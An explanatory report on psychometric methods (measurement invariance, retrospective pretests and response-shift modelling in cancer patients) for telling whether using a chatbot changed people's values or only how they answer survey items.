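# Detecting whether an AI changed people or only changed how they answer survey questions

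## What an answer to a survey question is made of

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, depression or the importance a person gives to tradition. Its usual instrument is the questionnaire. Researchers who want to know whether AI is changing human values have mostly used questionnaires too. They give people a set of questions or statements, called items, before and after they use an AI system, and infer their values from the answers. This inference can fail because people's answers can change without their values changing, or the reverse. Educational testers and medical researchers faced this problem decades before chatbots existed, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

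In March, a research team asks Ines, a hypothetical physiotherapist, how far she agrees with the statement "Being successful is important to me" on a scale from 1 to 6. She ticks 4. For a month she uses a chatbot to plan her week and to talk over whether she should open her own practice. In April she ticks 5. The statement resembles one of the short portraits that *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) recommended for the European Social Survey: "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." Respondents tick one of six boxes, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

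Ines may have ticked 5 because she now cares more about success. She may also care exactly as much as before but read the word differently. People can understand the word in different ways. In research described in *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021), people in Brazil, India and the UK gave concrete examples of 23 values, including success, and it was rare for more than half of the participants in a country to mention the same example. The samples in that study, *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, were small, with around 35 people per country responding to each value. Ines may also have fallen into the habit of ticking higher boxes, guessed that the researchers expected a change, pasted the questionnaire into the chatbot, or been in a better mood on the second day.

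If she had ticked 4 again, there would be nearly as many possible explanations. Her values may not have changed, or they may have changed too little to move her answer to another box. Her values and the standard she judges herself by may have shifted together. Or she may have remembered her first answer and repeated it.

### The measurement model

Psychometricians write the answer to an item as a sum:

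answer = τ + λθ + error

Here θ (theta) is the latent variable, the value that the item is meant to measure. It has no natural unit, so researchers choose one. In this report, θ is 0 for the average person in March and 1 for a person one standard deviation above that average. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer from someone whose θ is 0. The loading λ (lambda) is how many boxes the expected answer rises when θ rises by one unit. The error is whatever else affected the answer on that day.

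Suppose that the success item has τ = 3.5 and λ = 0.8, and that Ines stands at θ = 1. Her expected answer in March is 3.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.3. She ticked 4, so the error was −0.3. The 5 in April then has at least four explanations, and all of them fit perfectly:

- θ rose to 1.875, since 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.875 = 5.0
- τ rose to 4.2, since 4.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.0
- λ rose to 1.5, since 3.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 5.0
- nothing lasting changed and the error was +0.7, since 4.3 + 0.7 = 5.0

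With one item and one person there is no way to choose among them. (Strictly, τ and λ describe how an item works in a group of people at a given date, and researchers estimate them from many respondents. Ines has her own here only to keep the arithmetic short.)

The last explanation is usually underrated. Schwartz reports two studies in which students filled in the portraits twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany. The two scores for achievement, the value that the success item belongs to, correlated at .83 and .82. Those are good figures for a short questionnaire. But achievement scores among Israeli students had a standard deviation of about one point, so a correlation of .83 means that the differences between the two sittings had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Shifts of half a point were therefore common among students who had received no treatment, and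 a single item will be noisier than a score that averages several.

### Where an AI could act

A month of using a chatbot could change any term in the sum. If talking about her own practice has made success matter more to Ines, θ has risen, which is the effect the researchers are looking for.

Suppose instead that the chatbot has kept offering her stories of founders who work every weekend. Compared with them, she may feel only moderately ambitious and tick a lower box than she would have ticked in March with the same θ. If so, her τ has fallen. Psychologists call this recalibration, one of three kinds of response shift. An intercept can also move for reasons unrelated to the respondent's standards. One item in a well-known four-item measure of "materialist" values is about fighting rising prices. Clarke and colleagues, whose work Schwartz cites, showed that replacing it with an item about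 creating jobs changes how many people count as materialists. The jobs item yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item yields more when inflation is high. An item about job security could have the same problem in a year when AI was in the news for replacing workers.

The loading λ changes when an item becomes a better or worse indicator of the value. If heavy users of a planning assistant start to take "successful" to mean "having finished today's list", their answers will depend less on how much they value achievement, and λ will drop.

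Response style, a person's habitual way of using the scale, affects their answers to all items. Schwartz notes that some respondents rate most values as highly important while others keep to the middle, and recommends correcting for this, for instance by subtracting each person's average over all 21 items. If Ines has simply become more emphatic, her success answer goes from 4 to 5 while her average goes from, say, 3.6 to 4.6, and the corrected score is 0.4 both times. But the correction would also make someone who really did come to care more about everything look unchanged.

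Finally, the AI may write the answer. The sum still produces a number, but the θ in it is no longer the respondent's.

A randomized control group removes some of these difficulties. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) points out that being asked about values can itself change them. Both groups answer the same questions, so this effect should largely cancel in a comparison between them. Randomization cannot cancel a change in τ, λ or response style that the AI itself causes, because that change appears only in the treated group, as a change in θ would.

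The possibilities reduce to four cases.

| | Values changed | Values unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers changed** | Ines has come to care more about success and ticks 5 instead of 4. | Ines cares as much as before, but "successful" now makes her think of finishing her daily tasks, which always mattered to her. She ticks 5 instead of 4. |
| **Answers unchanged** | Ines cares more about success, but now compares herself with the founders in the chatbot's stories. She ticks 4 again. | Ines used the chatbot for recipes and cares as much about success as before. She ticks 4 again. |

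A researcher can see which row of the table a result falls in and wants to know which column. The lower left cell is the easiest to overlook, because people rarely try to explain a null result. Small changes that cancel out are enough to produce one. If θ rises from 1 to 1.5, it adds 0.4 to the expected answer, and a fall in τ from 3.5 to 3.1 takes 0.4 away. The expected answer is then 3.1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.3, the same as in March.

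### Measurement invariance

Comparisons are safe when the items work in the same way on both sides. This condition is called measurement invariance, and it means that people with the same θ give the same expected answers, whatever their group, the date or their exposure to AI. The formal definition is stricter and covers the whole distribution of answers. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, write it as F(y | η, g) = F(y | η), where y is the answer, η is their symbol for the latent variable and g is the group. If we know a person's latent value, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answer. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that invariance makes groups' scores comparable, though the scores may still differ.

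Several items measuring the same value make the condition testable, at least in part. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, sets out the algebra. Write κ for the average θ in a group. The difference between the April and March averages on an item is then

(τ_April − τ_March) + (λ_April κ_April − λ_March κ_March)

If the intercepts and loadings are the same in both months, this simplifies to λ(κ_April − κ_March), so dividing each item's change by its loading must give the same change in κ. Suppose the success item has a loading of 0.8 and an item about being admired for one's abilities has a loading of 0.4. If a real rise in the value adds 0.4 boxes to the success item, it must add 0.2 to the admiration item. If the admiration item rises by 0.6 instead, something other than κ has changed.

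Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same items measure the same latent variables | No quantities yet |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | How θ varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Average θ |
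| Strict | Also the error variances | Average θ; in selection, also individuals, according to Meredith |

A before-and-after study of values compares averages, so it needs the scalar level. Many studies in other fields have tested only the lower levels. Wu and colleagues cite a review of applied psychology from 2000 in which 99% of the studies that tested invariance had examined the loadings and only 12% the intercepts. Their own analysis suggests that stopping at the loadings can miss many failures. They compared seven countries in pairs, 21 in all, on a mathematics test from 1999. All 21 pairs passed at the configural level, 19 at the metric level, and only 7 at the scalar level. None of those 7 paired an English-speaking country with an East Asian one.

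Specialists disagree about whether strict invariance is necessary. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that fairness in employment and admissions testing requires it, and Wu and colleagues hold that all invariance requires it. Leitgöb and colleagues observe that most applied researchers skip it because they can compare average θ without it. The applied researchers seem to be right about averages, provided the errors are random. For individuals, even strict invariance may not be enough. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that two people with the same total score should receive different estimates of θ if their groups have different averages, because part of any score is error and the best estimate is closer than the score to the average of the person's own group. In a resilience questionnaire that Sočan re-analysed,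 more educated respondents had an average θ about a third of a standard deviation higher. But by Sočan's formula, if one person from each group had the score typical of the less educated group, their estimates would differ by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

### Testing one level against the next

Each level after the first is nested in the one before it, meaning that it is the same model with extra constraints. For example, the metric model is the configural model with the loadings held equal. A constrained model can never fit the data better than the freer one, so researchers check how much worse it fits. They fit the configural model first, then hold the loadings equal, then the intercepts as well, and stop when the fit worsens too much.

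Researchers commonly decide what is too much in one of two ways. The older method tests whether the difference between the two models' chi-square statistics, which measure misfit, is larger than chance would produce. But chi-square grows with sample size, so in a large study a trivial difference in one intercept is enough to fail the test. The newer method uses the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit, and allows a drop of up to about 0.01.

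The two can disagree about the same data. *The mediating role of psychological entitlement*, a 2026 study, followed college students over three waves and tested, among other things, a scale of prosocial behaviour:

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 133.96 | 72 | .995 |
| Metric | 136.47 | 80 | .996 |
| Scalar | 187.90 | 90 | .993 |

Holding the loadings equal adds 2.5 to chi-square for 8 degrees of freedom, which is well within chance. Holding the intercepts equal adds 51.4 for 10 degrees of freedom, where anything above 18.3 is significant at the 5% level, so scalar invariance fails by the older chi-square rule. But the CFI falls by only 0.003, and the researchers accepted scalar invariance on that criterion. This is defensible for their purpose, which was to relate the scales to one another. Someone looking for a small effect of AI on average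 values should be more careful, because an intercept shift that barely changes the CFI could be as large as the effect.

When the scalar model fails, some items may still have equal loadings and intercepts. Under partial invariance, researchers compare averages while holding these parameters equal for only some items, called anchors, and letting the others differ. The minimum is two anchors. Leitgöb and colleagues report that simulations conflict on whether so few are enough, though the more recent ones are favourable under various conditions. The comparison depends on which items are chosen as anchors. An item that works differently for people with the same θ shows differential item functioning, and using it as an anchor distorts the estimate of θ.

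Most psychologists do not test at all. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that tests were rare and poorly reported and that violations were frequent, so that reported differences between groups, including experimental groups, may not come from the latent variable alone. A pass is no guarantee either, as Bratt (2025) emphasizes. One reason follows from the model itself. Suppose that the AI shifts every intercept in proportion to the item's loading, adding λc to each. Then

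(τ + λc) + λθ = τ + λ(θ + c)

The left side describes people whose values stayed the same while their standards moved, and the right side describes people whose values rose by c. Both predict the same answers to every item, so no test on those answers can tell them apart. Invariance tests detect changes that affect items unevenly, but ruling out a change that affects all items evenly requires evidence from outside the battery.

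### Values, value priorities and attitudes

So far θ has stood for "the value" without a definition. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that people rank by importance. The importance a person gives one value relative to the others is a value priority. An attitude is narrower. Hanel and colleagues define it as liking or disliking a particular thing. For example, Ines may value achievement but dislike her clinic's bonus scheme.

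A changed attitude is weak evidence of a changed value, because different values can lead people to the same opinion. In Schwartz's example, someone who names protecting freedom of speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. If a chatbot persuades Ines that the bonus scheme is fair, she may have learned something about the scheme without changing any of her values.

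Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to context. An hour spent on a business plan may make achievement a higher priority for Ines when she fills in a questionnaire straight afterwards. Her θ is then really higher at that moment. This raises her answers to all the achievement items in proportion to their loadings, so they will pass an invariance test. The test helps to establish that θ moved, but only a later measurement can show whether a lasting value did. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a shift that was visible immediately after a conversation with a chatbot had almost disappeared one task later. But some effects last longer, and they also cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to change values and involving no AI, whose effects researchers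 could still detect after four weeks.

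## Training courses: participants who re-rated their earlier selves

Invariance tests miss a change of standard that shifts all the items together, but respondents may know that their standards changed. Evaluators of training courses began asking participants about such changes in the 1970s, after one course seemed to have had the opposite of its intended effect.

### A workshop that seemed to make people more dogmatic

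The psychologist George Howard and his colleagues evaluated an Air Force workshop on communication skills that was meant to make participants less dogmatic. Participants rated their own dogmatism before and after, and the ratings went up. According to *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007), the researchers then interviewed the participants and learned that the workshop had changed how dogmatic they thought they had been when they arrived. For example, someone who thinks of himself as open-minded may discover in a listening exercise how often he interrupts. He will then rate himself as more dogmatic than he did at the start, even if he now interrupts less.

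In *Response-Shift Bias*, Howard (1980) made the general point that an intervention can change the standard people use to evaluate themselves, and that when it does, even a randomized experiment may give an invalid result.

Howard and colleagues published the workshop study in 1979 together with four other studies. In the second study, they repeated the workshop and divided the participants into two groups. One group rated their dogmatism before and after the workshop, as usual, and reported no change. The other group rated both their present and their earlier dogmatism after the workshop. Of these participants, 71% reported having become less dogmatic, which agreed with their written comments on the workshop. The two groups' ratings of their present selves did not differ significantly, so the difference in reported change came from the "before" ratings.

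That result could not show which "before" rating was right, so the researchers added measures that did not depend on self-rating. In the third study, they randomly assigned women who had scored as highly feminine on a sex-role questionnaire either to a control group or to groups that practised skills stereotyped as masculine. The women responded to eight taped situations before and after the training, and the researchers coded their replies. Ordinary before-and-after ratings showed a significant effect in 4 of 12 analyses, and retrospective ratings in 8 of 12. Retrospectively reported changes also correlated more highly with the changes in the coded replies. In the fifth study, students interviewed volunteer clients before and after a semester-long course in helping skills. Judges' ratings of the interviews and the comparison using retrospective ratings both showed an improvement, but the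 ordinary comparison showed no overall effect.

The judges' ratings are good evidence that the students improved, but weaker evidence that the students rated their earlier selves accurately, since a student who assumed that a semester's work must have helped would also have reported improvement. The correlations in the third study are stronger evidence of accuracy because they concern individual women, though Howard and colleagues advised caution, as differences between two ratings are often unreliable.

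### Computing change from three scores

Howard recommended adding the retrospective rating to the usual two. Evaluators call it the retrospective pretest, and medical researchers call it the then-test. Suppose that a trainee rates her listening at 6 out of 10 before a course and again at 6 after it. After the course she also rates her earlier self, and gives a 4. The usual formulas, as set out in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (2021), are:

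- recalibration = before − retrospective = 6 − 4 = 2
- change = after − retrospective = 6 − 4 = 2

The ordinary comparison shows no change. By these formulas, she improved by two points, but her standard also became stricter by two points, so her answer stayed the same.

The measurement model explains why the third score helps. If the loading is 1, and her skill θ rose from 0 to 2 while the intercept τ fell from 6 to 4, her rating is 6 + 0 = 6 before the course and 4 + 2 = 6 after it. Her retrospective rating is 4 + 0 = 4, because it combines the old θ with the new τ. No ordinary rating combines the two, so a retrospective pretest could in principle expose even a shift that moves every item together.

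This works only if the trainee applies the same standard to both ratings she makes after the course and remembers her earlier self correctly. If her memory is off by r points, the retrospective rating becomes 4 + r, and the estimated changes in her skill and her standard are both off by r points. A trainee whose skill and standard had both stayed the same would also give scores of 6, 6 and 4 if she remembered herself as two points worse than she was.

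Researchers usually apply the formulas to group averages, which can hide recalibration. If half of the trainees become stricter and half more lenient, the average recalibration can be zero even though every trainee's standard changed. Nimon and Allen also cite an objection by Craig, Palus and Rogolsky that once the standard has changed, the first 6 and the retrospective 4 are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them is hard to interpret.

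### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager had already divided change into three types in 1976, for research on organizations. Alpha change is a change in the level of something, judged by a constant standard. Beta change, which Howard found, is a change in the standard. Gamma change is a change in the concept. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, describe it as a redefinition of the variable that people are rating.

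For Ines, coming to care more about success would be alpha change, and starting to measure herself against the founders in the chatbot's stories would be beta change. It would be gamma change if "successful" meant "respected by colleagues" to her in March and "owning a practice" in April.

A retrospective pretest can correct only for beta change. Suppose that Ines ticked 4 in March, when she took the question to be about the respect of colleagues, and 5 in April, when gamma change had led her to take it to be about owning a practice. If she now rates her March self at 2, the formulas give a change of 3. If her memory is right, this may well describe how much more she cares about owning a practice, but it doesn't tell the researchers whether the respect of colleagues still matters to her. The "recalibration" of 4 − 2 is then a difference between answers to two different questions with the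 same wording. Statistical methods, which medical researchers later applied to cancer patients, look for such changes in the pattern of answers without relying on anyone's memory.

### Other reasons for a low retrospective rating

Howard and colleagues tested the most obvious rival explanation, forgetting, in their fifth study by asking the students at the end to recall the ratings they had given at the start. On average, the recalled ratings were almost identical to the recorded ones and significantly different from the retrospective ones. The students remembered their original answers but no longer agreed with them. In interviews, they were typically aware of the discrepancy and gave reasons why their first ratings had been wrong. This is the best evidence in the five studies that standards had changed.

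A student can remember giving herself a 6 and still lower it to a 4 because she believes that a semester of training must have taught her something. *Assessment of two different types of bias*, a study of medical students, found that they rated their earlier performance slightly lower in retrospect than they had at the time, which increased their apparent gain by 3.3% on average. When students could compare the two ratings directly, the gain grew by another 1.4%, and the researchers suggest that students who believed they had learned a lot may have exaggerated the difference. Both effects are small, but such beliefs probably have more influence on ratings of a vaguer quality, such as open-mindedness.

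People may also want to report an improvement, to please the trainer or to justify the time they spent. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* reports larger effects after adjusting for response shift with a then-test. This would happen if participants had come to judge themselves by a stricter standard, but also if they wanted to feel they had spent the weeks well. Comparing them with an untreated control group cannot show which explanation is right. The control women in Howard's third study did not significantly revise their earlier ratings, but they also had no training whose benefits they might want to report. A control group that took an equally long course on something else would be more informative.

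### Retrospective ratings compared with recorded ones

In *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, McPhail and Haines (2010) repeated Howard's memory check at a Brisbane hospital and got the opposite result. They asked 101 older patients to rate their health from 0 to 100 soon after admission and again just before discharge, after a median stay of 38 days. At discharge, the patients also rated how their health had been on admission, then tried to recall the number they had first given.

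| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Health on admission, as rated on admission | 63.2 |
| Health on admission, as rated at discharge | 45.7 |
| The number given on admission, as recalled at discharge | 47.5 |
| Health at discharge | 72.5 |

The ordinary comparison shows an improvement of about 9 points, and the retrospective one shows about 27. Patients' original and retrospective ratings of their health on admission differ by 17.5 points. The gap between the rating they gave and the rating they remembered giving accounts for 15.7 of those points, which leaves only 1.8 for recalibration. McPhail and Haines concluded that recall bias could explain much of the disagreement.

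Blome and Augustin (2016), in *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing*, doubt that a recall question can fully separate a changed standard from a memory error. A patient who has forgotten her original number may think back to how she felt and choose a number using her current standard, which makes a changed standard look like a memory error. The Brisbane patients also answered the recall question after the retrospective one, so they could easily repeat the number they had just chosen. Recalibration may therefore account for more than 1.8 points, but the four averages cannot show how much more. Blome and Augustin found that some researchers interpreted such gaps by taking the retrospective change as true and mentioning memory as a limitation, while others took the ordinary change as true and attributed the rest to memory.

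In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud while answering seven questions before radiotherapy. When treatment ended, typically about six weeks later, the patients answered the same questions about their present and their earlier condition. If the method works as intended, patients should reason more similarly for two ratings made on the same day than for ratings made weeks apart. The researchers instead found differences in 401 of 701 comparisons between same-day ratings and in 382 of 701 between ratings from the first and last interviews. For standards of comparison, the part of the reasoning that matters for recalibration, the counts were 83 and 70. One woman rated her current quality of life at 3 because she compared it with her life before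 the diagnosis. A few minutes later she rated her earlier quality of life at 7 because she compared it with her current life.

Patients' recall was no more reliable. In 102 of 162 retrospective answers, they thought of a different period than they had in the first interview, or described their condition at that time differently. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues concluded that the method may amount to "replacing one set of biases with another". The sample was small, and the counts are too close to show that retrospective ratings are worse than ordinary ones. But they don't support the assumption that people apply the same standard to two ratings because they make them on the same day.

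### Asking AI users about their earlier selves

Researchers first used retrospective ratings when they had no earlier measurement, as in a 1951 study of how racially mixed housing affected prejudice. Studies of people who already use chatbots have the same problem, and asking those people to rate their earlier selves is an obvious and easy solution.

The wording of the question matters. "How would you have answered in March?" asks Ines to reproduce her old answer, old standard included. "Looking back, how important was success to you in March?" asks for a new judgement by her present standard, and only this is a retrospective pretest. With the recorded answers of 4 in March and 5 in April, three plausible replies would give these results:

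| Retrospective rating | Recalibration | Change | Another way to get this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Ines assumes that a month of talking about her own practice must have made her more ambitious. |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | She remembers her first answer and repeats it. |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | She has come to care more about success, has not noticed, and assumes that she always felt this way. |

The last row is the most worrying for research on AI. Howard's trainees knew that a course was supposed to change them and in which direction, whereas many AI users do not notice that they have been influenced. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, studied a similar situation without AI. They recorded students' beliefs about whether spanking is an effective form of discipline. In a later session, the students read a one-sided text, stated their current beliefs and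 tried to recall their initial ones. Students whose text contradicted their beliefs were more likely to change them, and recollections tended to be biased towards current beliefs. The first of the two experiments had 128 participants, according to The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters. People may remember how much they cared about something better than they remember a belief about what works, which is what these experiments tested. If they do not, the formulas will misclassify successful persuasion as recalibration. A researcher with no recorded answer from March would see a rating of 5 for both before and after, and conclude that nothing had changed.

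A retrospective rating that matches the present one is very weak evidence that a user's values stayed the same. If the two ratings differ, the user believes she has changed. The difference is better evidence that the standard she rates herself by has changed when she remembers her old answer and can explain what was wrong with it, as Howard's students could.

A recorded first measurement is useful, but taking it can change later answers. Sprangers and Hoogstraten (1989), in *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs*, found in a communication course for 37 hospital employees that completing the first questionnaire clearly affected both the later self-ratings and the retrospective ones. To check for this effect, researchers could leave out the first questionnaire for a random part of the sample. They could also randomly assign people to a chatbot that discusses their ambitions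 or to one that only helps with recipes. The two groups would have had the same values on average at the start, so a difference between their retrospective ratings would mean that the chatbot that discusses ambitions had altered either the users' standards or their picture of their earlier selves.

To distinguish changed standards from faulty memory, researchers could add a factual question. Blome and Augustin describe a study that asked patients with multiple sclerosis about their past use of walking aids. Standards should not affect those answers, so any discrepancy should come from memory. Ines could say how many evenings she spent on her business plan in March, and researchers could check her answer against her calendar. But Blome and Augustin think people probably remember such facts better than feelings, so she could be right about the evenings and still be wrong about how much success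 had mattered to her.

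## Cancer patients before and after surgery

A retrospective pretest relies on people's memory of their earlier selves. Medical researchers developed a method that needs only the ordinary answers from before and after. It looks for changes of meaning in how the answers to different questions relate to each other. The researchers became interested in the problem because they were puzzled that some patients with life-threatening diseases report a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) write in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* that such reports suggested patients come to understand the same questions differently as they go through new experiences.

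A man might rate his quality of life at 7 out of 10 before an operation for cancer of the oesophagus. Three months later he eats little, has to rest halfway up the stairs, and again gives a 7. His life may really be as good as before, because his family visits more often and the operation he dreaded is behind him. He may be comparing himself with sicker patients he met on the ward. Or he may no longer think about stairs when he rates his quality of life. A surgeon cannot tell from the two ratings how the operation affected his quality of life.

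### Three kinds of response shift

In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) gave medicine its working definition of response shift, "a change in the meaning of one's self-evaluation ...". The target construct is whatever the researchers want to measure, such as quality of life. They distinguished three kinds of response shift, and Vanier and colleagues give an example of each.

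Recalibration is the change of standard that Howard found among his trainees. For example, someone rates her chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, she can imagine worse pain than before, so she rates the same back pain at 3. In reprioritization, the parts of a concept change in importance. After a car crash leaves someone with permanent motor problems, good relationships may come to matter more for his quality of life than physical ability. Reconceptualization corresponds to gamma change. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health, although she used to think of it as physical.

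Reprioritization was the only new one of the three. Sprangers and Schwartz also proposed how the shifts happen. An event such as a diagnosis, which they call the catalyst, leads people to cope or to compare themselves with others, and this may change how they judge their own lives. In a study of AI influence, the catalyst would be the month with the chatbot.

Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) later tightened the definition in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*. Under their definition, response shift occurs only when answers change by more or less than the thing being measured, and a change in meaning is the reason. A patient who takes painkillers and reports less pain has adapted to his illness, but this is not response shift, because he really is in less pain.

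Vanier and colleagues express the first requirement as measurement invariance applied to changes. If researchers already know how much a patient's quality of life changed, also knowing how she coped with her illness should not help them predict how her answers changed.

### Oort's procedure

In 2005, the Dutch methodologist Frans Oort published a way to look for all three kinds. It uses structural equation modelling, a family of statistical methods that estimate latent variables together with their relations to the answers. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains the procedure with nine items that patients answer before and after chemotherapy, three each on physical, mental and social health. The procedure has four steps.

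1. Fit the measurement model to both occasions, with the same latent variables each time but without requiring equal loadings or intercepts. This model must fit well, because the researchers will compare all later models with it.
2. Hold all nine loadings and all nine intercepts equal across the two occasions. If the fit does not become significantly worse, stop, because there is no sign of response shift. This single overall test protects against the false alarms that would come from testing 18 parameters separately.
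3. If the fit does become worse, release the constraints one at a time. Try each, keep the release that improves the fit most, and repeat until further releases no longer help.
4. In the resulting model, compare the averages of the latent variables on the two occasions.

The researchers then interpret each difference that remains in the final model.

| What differs between the occasions | Interpretation | Example |
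|---|---|---|
| The pattern of loadings: an item starts or stops reflecting a latent variable | Reconceptualization | Answers about relations at work begin to depend on physical health. |
| The size of a loading | Reprioritization | Anxiety about the treatment plays a larger part in patients' mental health. |
| An intercept | Recalibration | Patients get used to nausea and rate it lower in the same state of physical health. |
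| An error variance | Nonuniform recalibration | Patients stretch or shrink the answer scale. |
| The average of a latent variable | True change | Patients' physical health gets worse. |

Oort originally distinguished uniform recalibration, which shifts all answers in the same direction by the same amount, from nonuniform recalibration. The 2021 guide, which Oort co-wrote, calls the distinction unnecessary. Error variances don't affect average answers, so they don't matter for estimating average change.

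Statistically, the final model is a case of partial invariance, in which the items that stay constrained serve as anchors. Oort added a psychological interpretation for each released parameter.

The third step can require judgement. In the guide's example, releasing the intercept of either "family relations" or "friendships" might improve the fit equally, and releasing one might make it unnecessary to release the other. Researchers then cannot tell from the data which item shifted, so they have to judge which shift is more plausible, for example by considering how many of the patients are married. Verdam and colleagues recommend trying several orders of release and putting more trust in shifts that appear repeatedly. They accept that researchers may still make different decisions.

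### Dividing an item's change into parts

Once the model has its estimates, simple algebra shows how much each kind of shift contributed to the change in an item. With κ for the average of the latent variable, as before, and 1 and 2 for the two occasions, the average answer changes by

(τ2 − τ1) + (λ2κ2 − λ1κ1)

The second bracket mixes a change in the loading with a change in the latent variable. To separate them, subtract λ1κ2 and add it back:

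(τ2 − τ1) + (λ2 − λ1)κ2 + λ1(κ2 − κ1)

The first part is recalibration, the second is reprioritization (or reconceptualization if one of the two loadings is zero), and the third is true change. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2015) gives a shorter version of the formula that ends in λ1κ2, because it sets the average before treatment to zero.

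Suppose that an item's intercept falls from 2.0 to 1.8, its loading rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the average of the latent variable rises from 0 to 0.5. Then

- recalibration = 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2
- reprioritization = (1.0 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1
- true change = 0.8 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.4

The average answer rises from 2.0 to 2.3. Someone who looked only at the answers would underestimate the true change by a quarter.

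The choice of convention affects the parts but not the total. If we had subtracted and added λ2κ1 instead, reprioritization would be (1.0 − 0.8) × 0 = 0 and true change would be 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. In Oort's version, true change is how much the item would have changed if its loading and intercept had stayed as they were before treatment, which is a sensible definition but not the only possible one.

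When a loading has changed, the split between recalibration and reprioritization also depends partly on where the researcher puts zero on the latent scale. If we put zero one unit lower, so that the latent average is 1 before surgery and 1.5 after, the same data give intercepts of 1.2 and 0.8. Recalibration is then −0.4 and reprioritization 0.3, while true change is still 0.4.

### The surgery patients

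Oort, Visser and Sprangers applied the procedure in 2005 to 170 newly diagnosed cancer patients. The figures below come from *The Impact of Response Shift on the Assessment of Change*, in which Verdam, Oort and Sprangers reanalyzed the same patients' data. These figures differ slightly from the 2005 ones because the newer model also included retrospective ratings.

Surgeons operated on 52 of the patients for cervical cancer, 46 for cancer of the oesophagus, 43 for pancreatic cancer and 29 for lung cancer. The patients filled in a fatigue questionnaire and the SF-36, a widely used health survey, before surgery and three months after it. The questionnaires gave nine scores per patient each time, and the model related these scores to three latent variables: general physical health, general mental health and general fitness.

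Holding the loadings and intercepts equal made the fit worse, and the search found four shifts. Each change in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the patients' individual changes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Negative numbers mean that patients got worse.

| Scale | Observed change | Response shift | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical functioning | −0.51 | none | −0.51 |
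| Role limitations due to physical health | −0.28 | +0.19 (recalibration) | −0.47 |
| Bodily pain | −0.25 | +0.17 (recalibration) | −0.42 |
| Social functioning | −0.09 | −0.10 (reprioritization) | +0.01 |
| General health | −0.01 | +0.14 (reconceptualization) | −0.15 |

The last row is a small example of the original puzzle. Patients rated their general health almost the same after surgery as before. According to the model, before surgery the rating mainly reflected their fitness, and afterward it also reflected their mental health. Their fitness had declined while their mental health had improved, and the two effects cancelled out.

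Patients' answers about pain and daily roles were better than their physical functioning would have predicted. They may have started to judge pain by a tougher standard after major surgery. But the 2021 guide points out that painkillers could produce the same result, because they reduce pain without making a patient physically healthier in other ways. The pain answers would then improve relative to the others, and the model would release the same intercept.

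The shift in social functioning also has an alternative explanation. Its loading on physical health rose, which under this procedure is taken to mean that social life became more important to the patients. But surgery may have kept the weakest patients at home while the stronger ones went out. Social life would then depend more on physical health, even if nobody's priorities had changed.

Accounting for the four shifts changed the estimated decline in general physical health from −0.59 to −0.72, and the estimated improvement in mental health from 0.45 to 0.48. Verdam and colleagues call this impact small, which is fair given the size of the operation's effects. But in a study of how a month of using a chatbot changes people's values, a correction of 0.13 could be as large as the whole effect.

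The improvement in mental health also helps explain why patients report a good quality of life after surgery. It suggests that some of them really do feel better in some ways, probably because they received the first questionnaire soon after a frightening diagnosis.

This method measures recalibration only relative to the other items that measure the same latent variable. Verdam and colleagues (2015) analysed single SF-36 items from 485 cancer patients before and after the start of anti-cancer treatment. Compared with the other symptoms on the same subscales, patients reported less difficulty with bathing and dressing (an effect of 0.51) and less nervousness (0.30), but more pain (−0.23) and less happiness (−0.16). Pain had shifted in the opposite direction in the surgery study. The two studies differed in both treatment and comparison items, and different comparison items alone can change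 the size or even the sign of a shift.

### Disagreements about the interpretation

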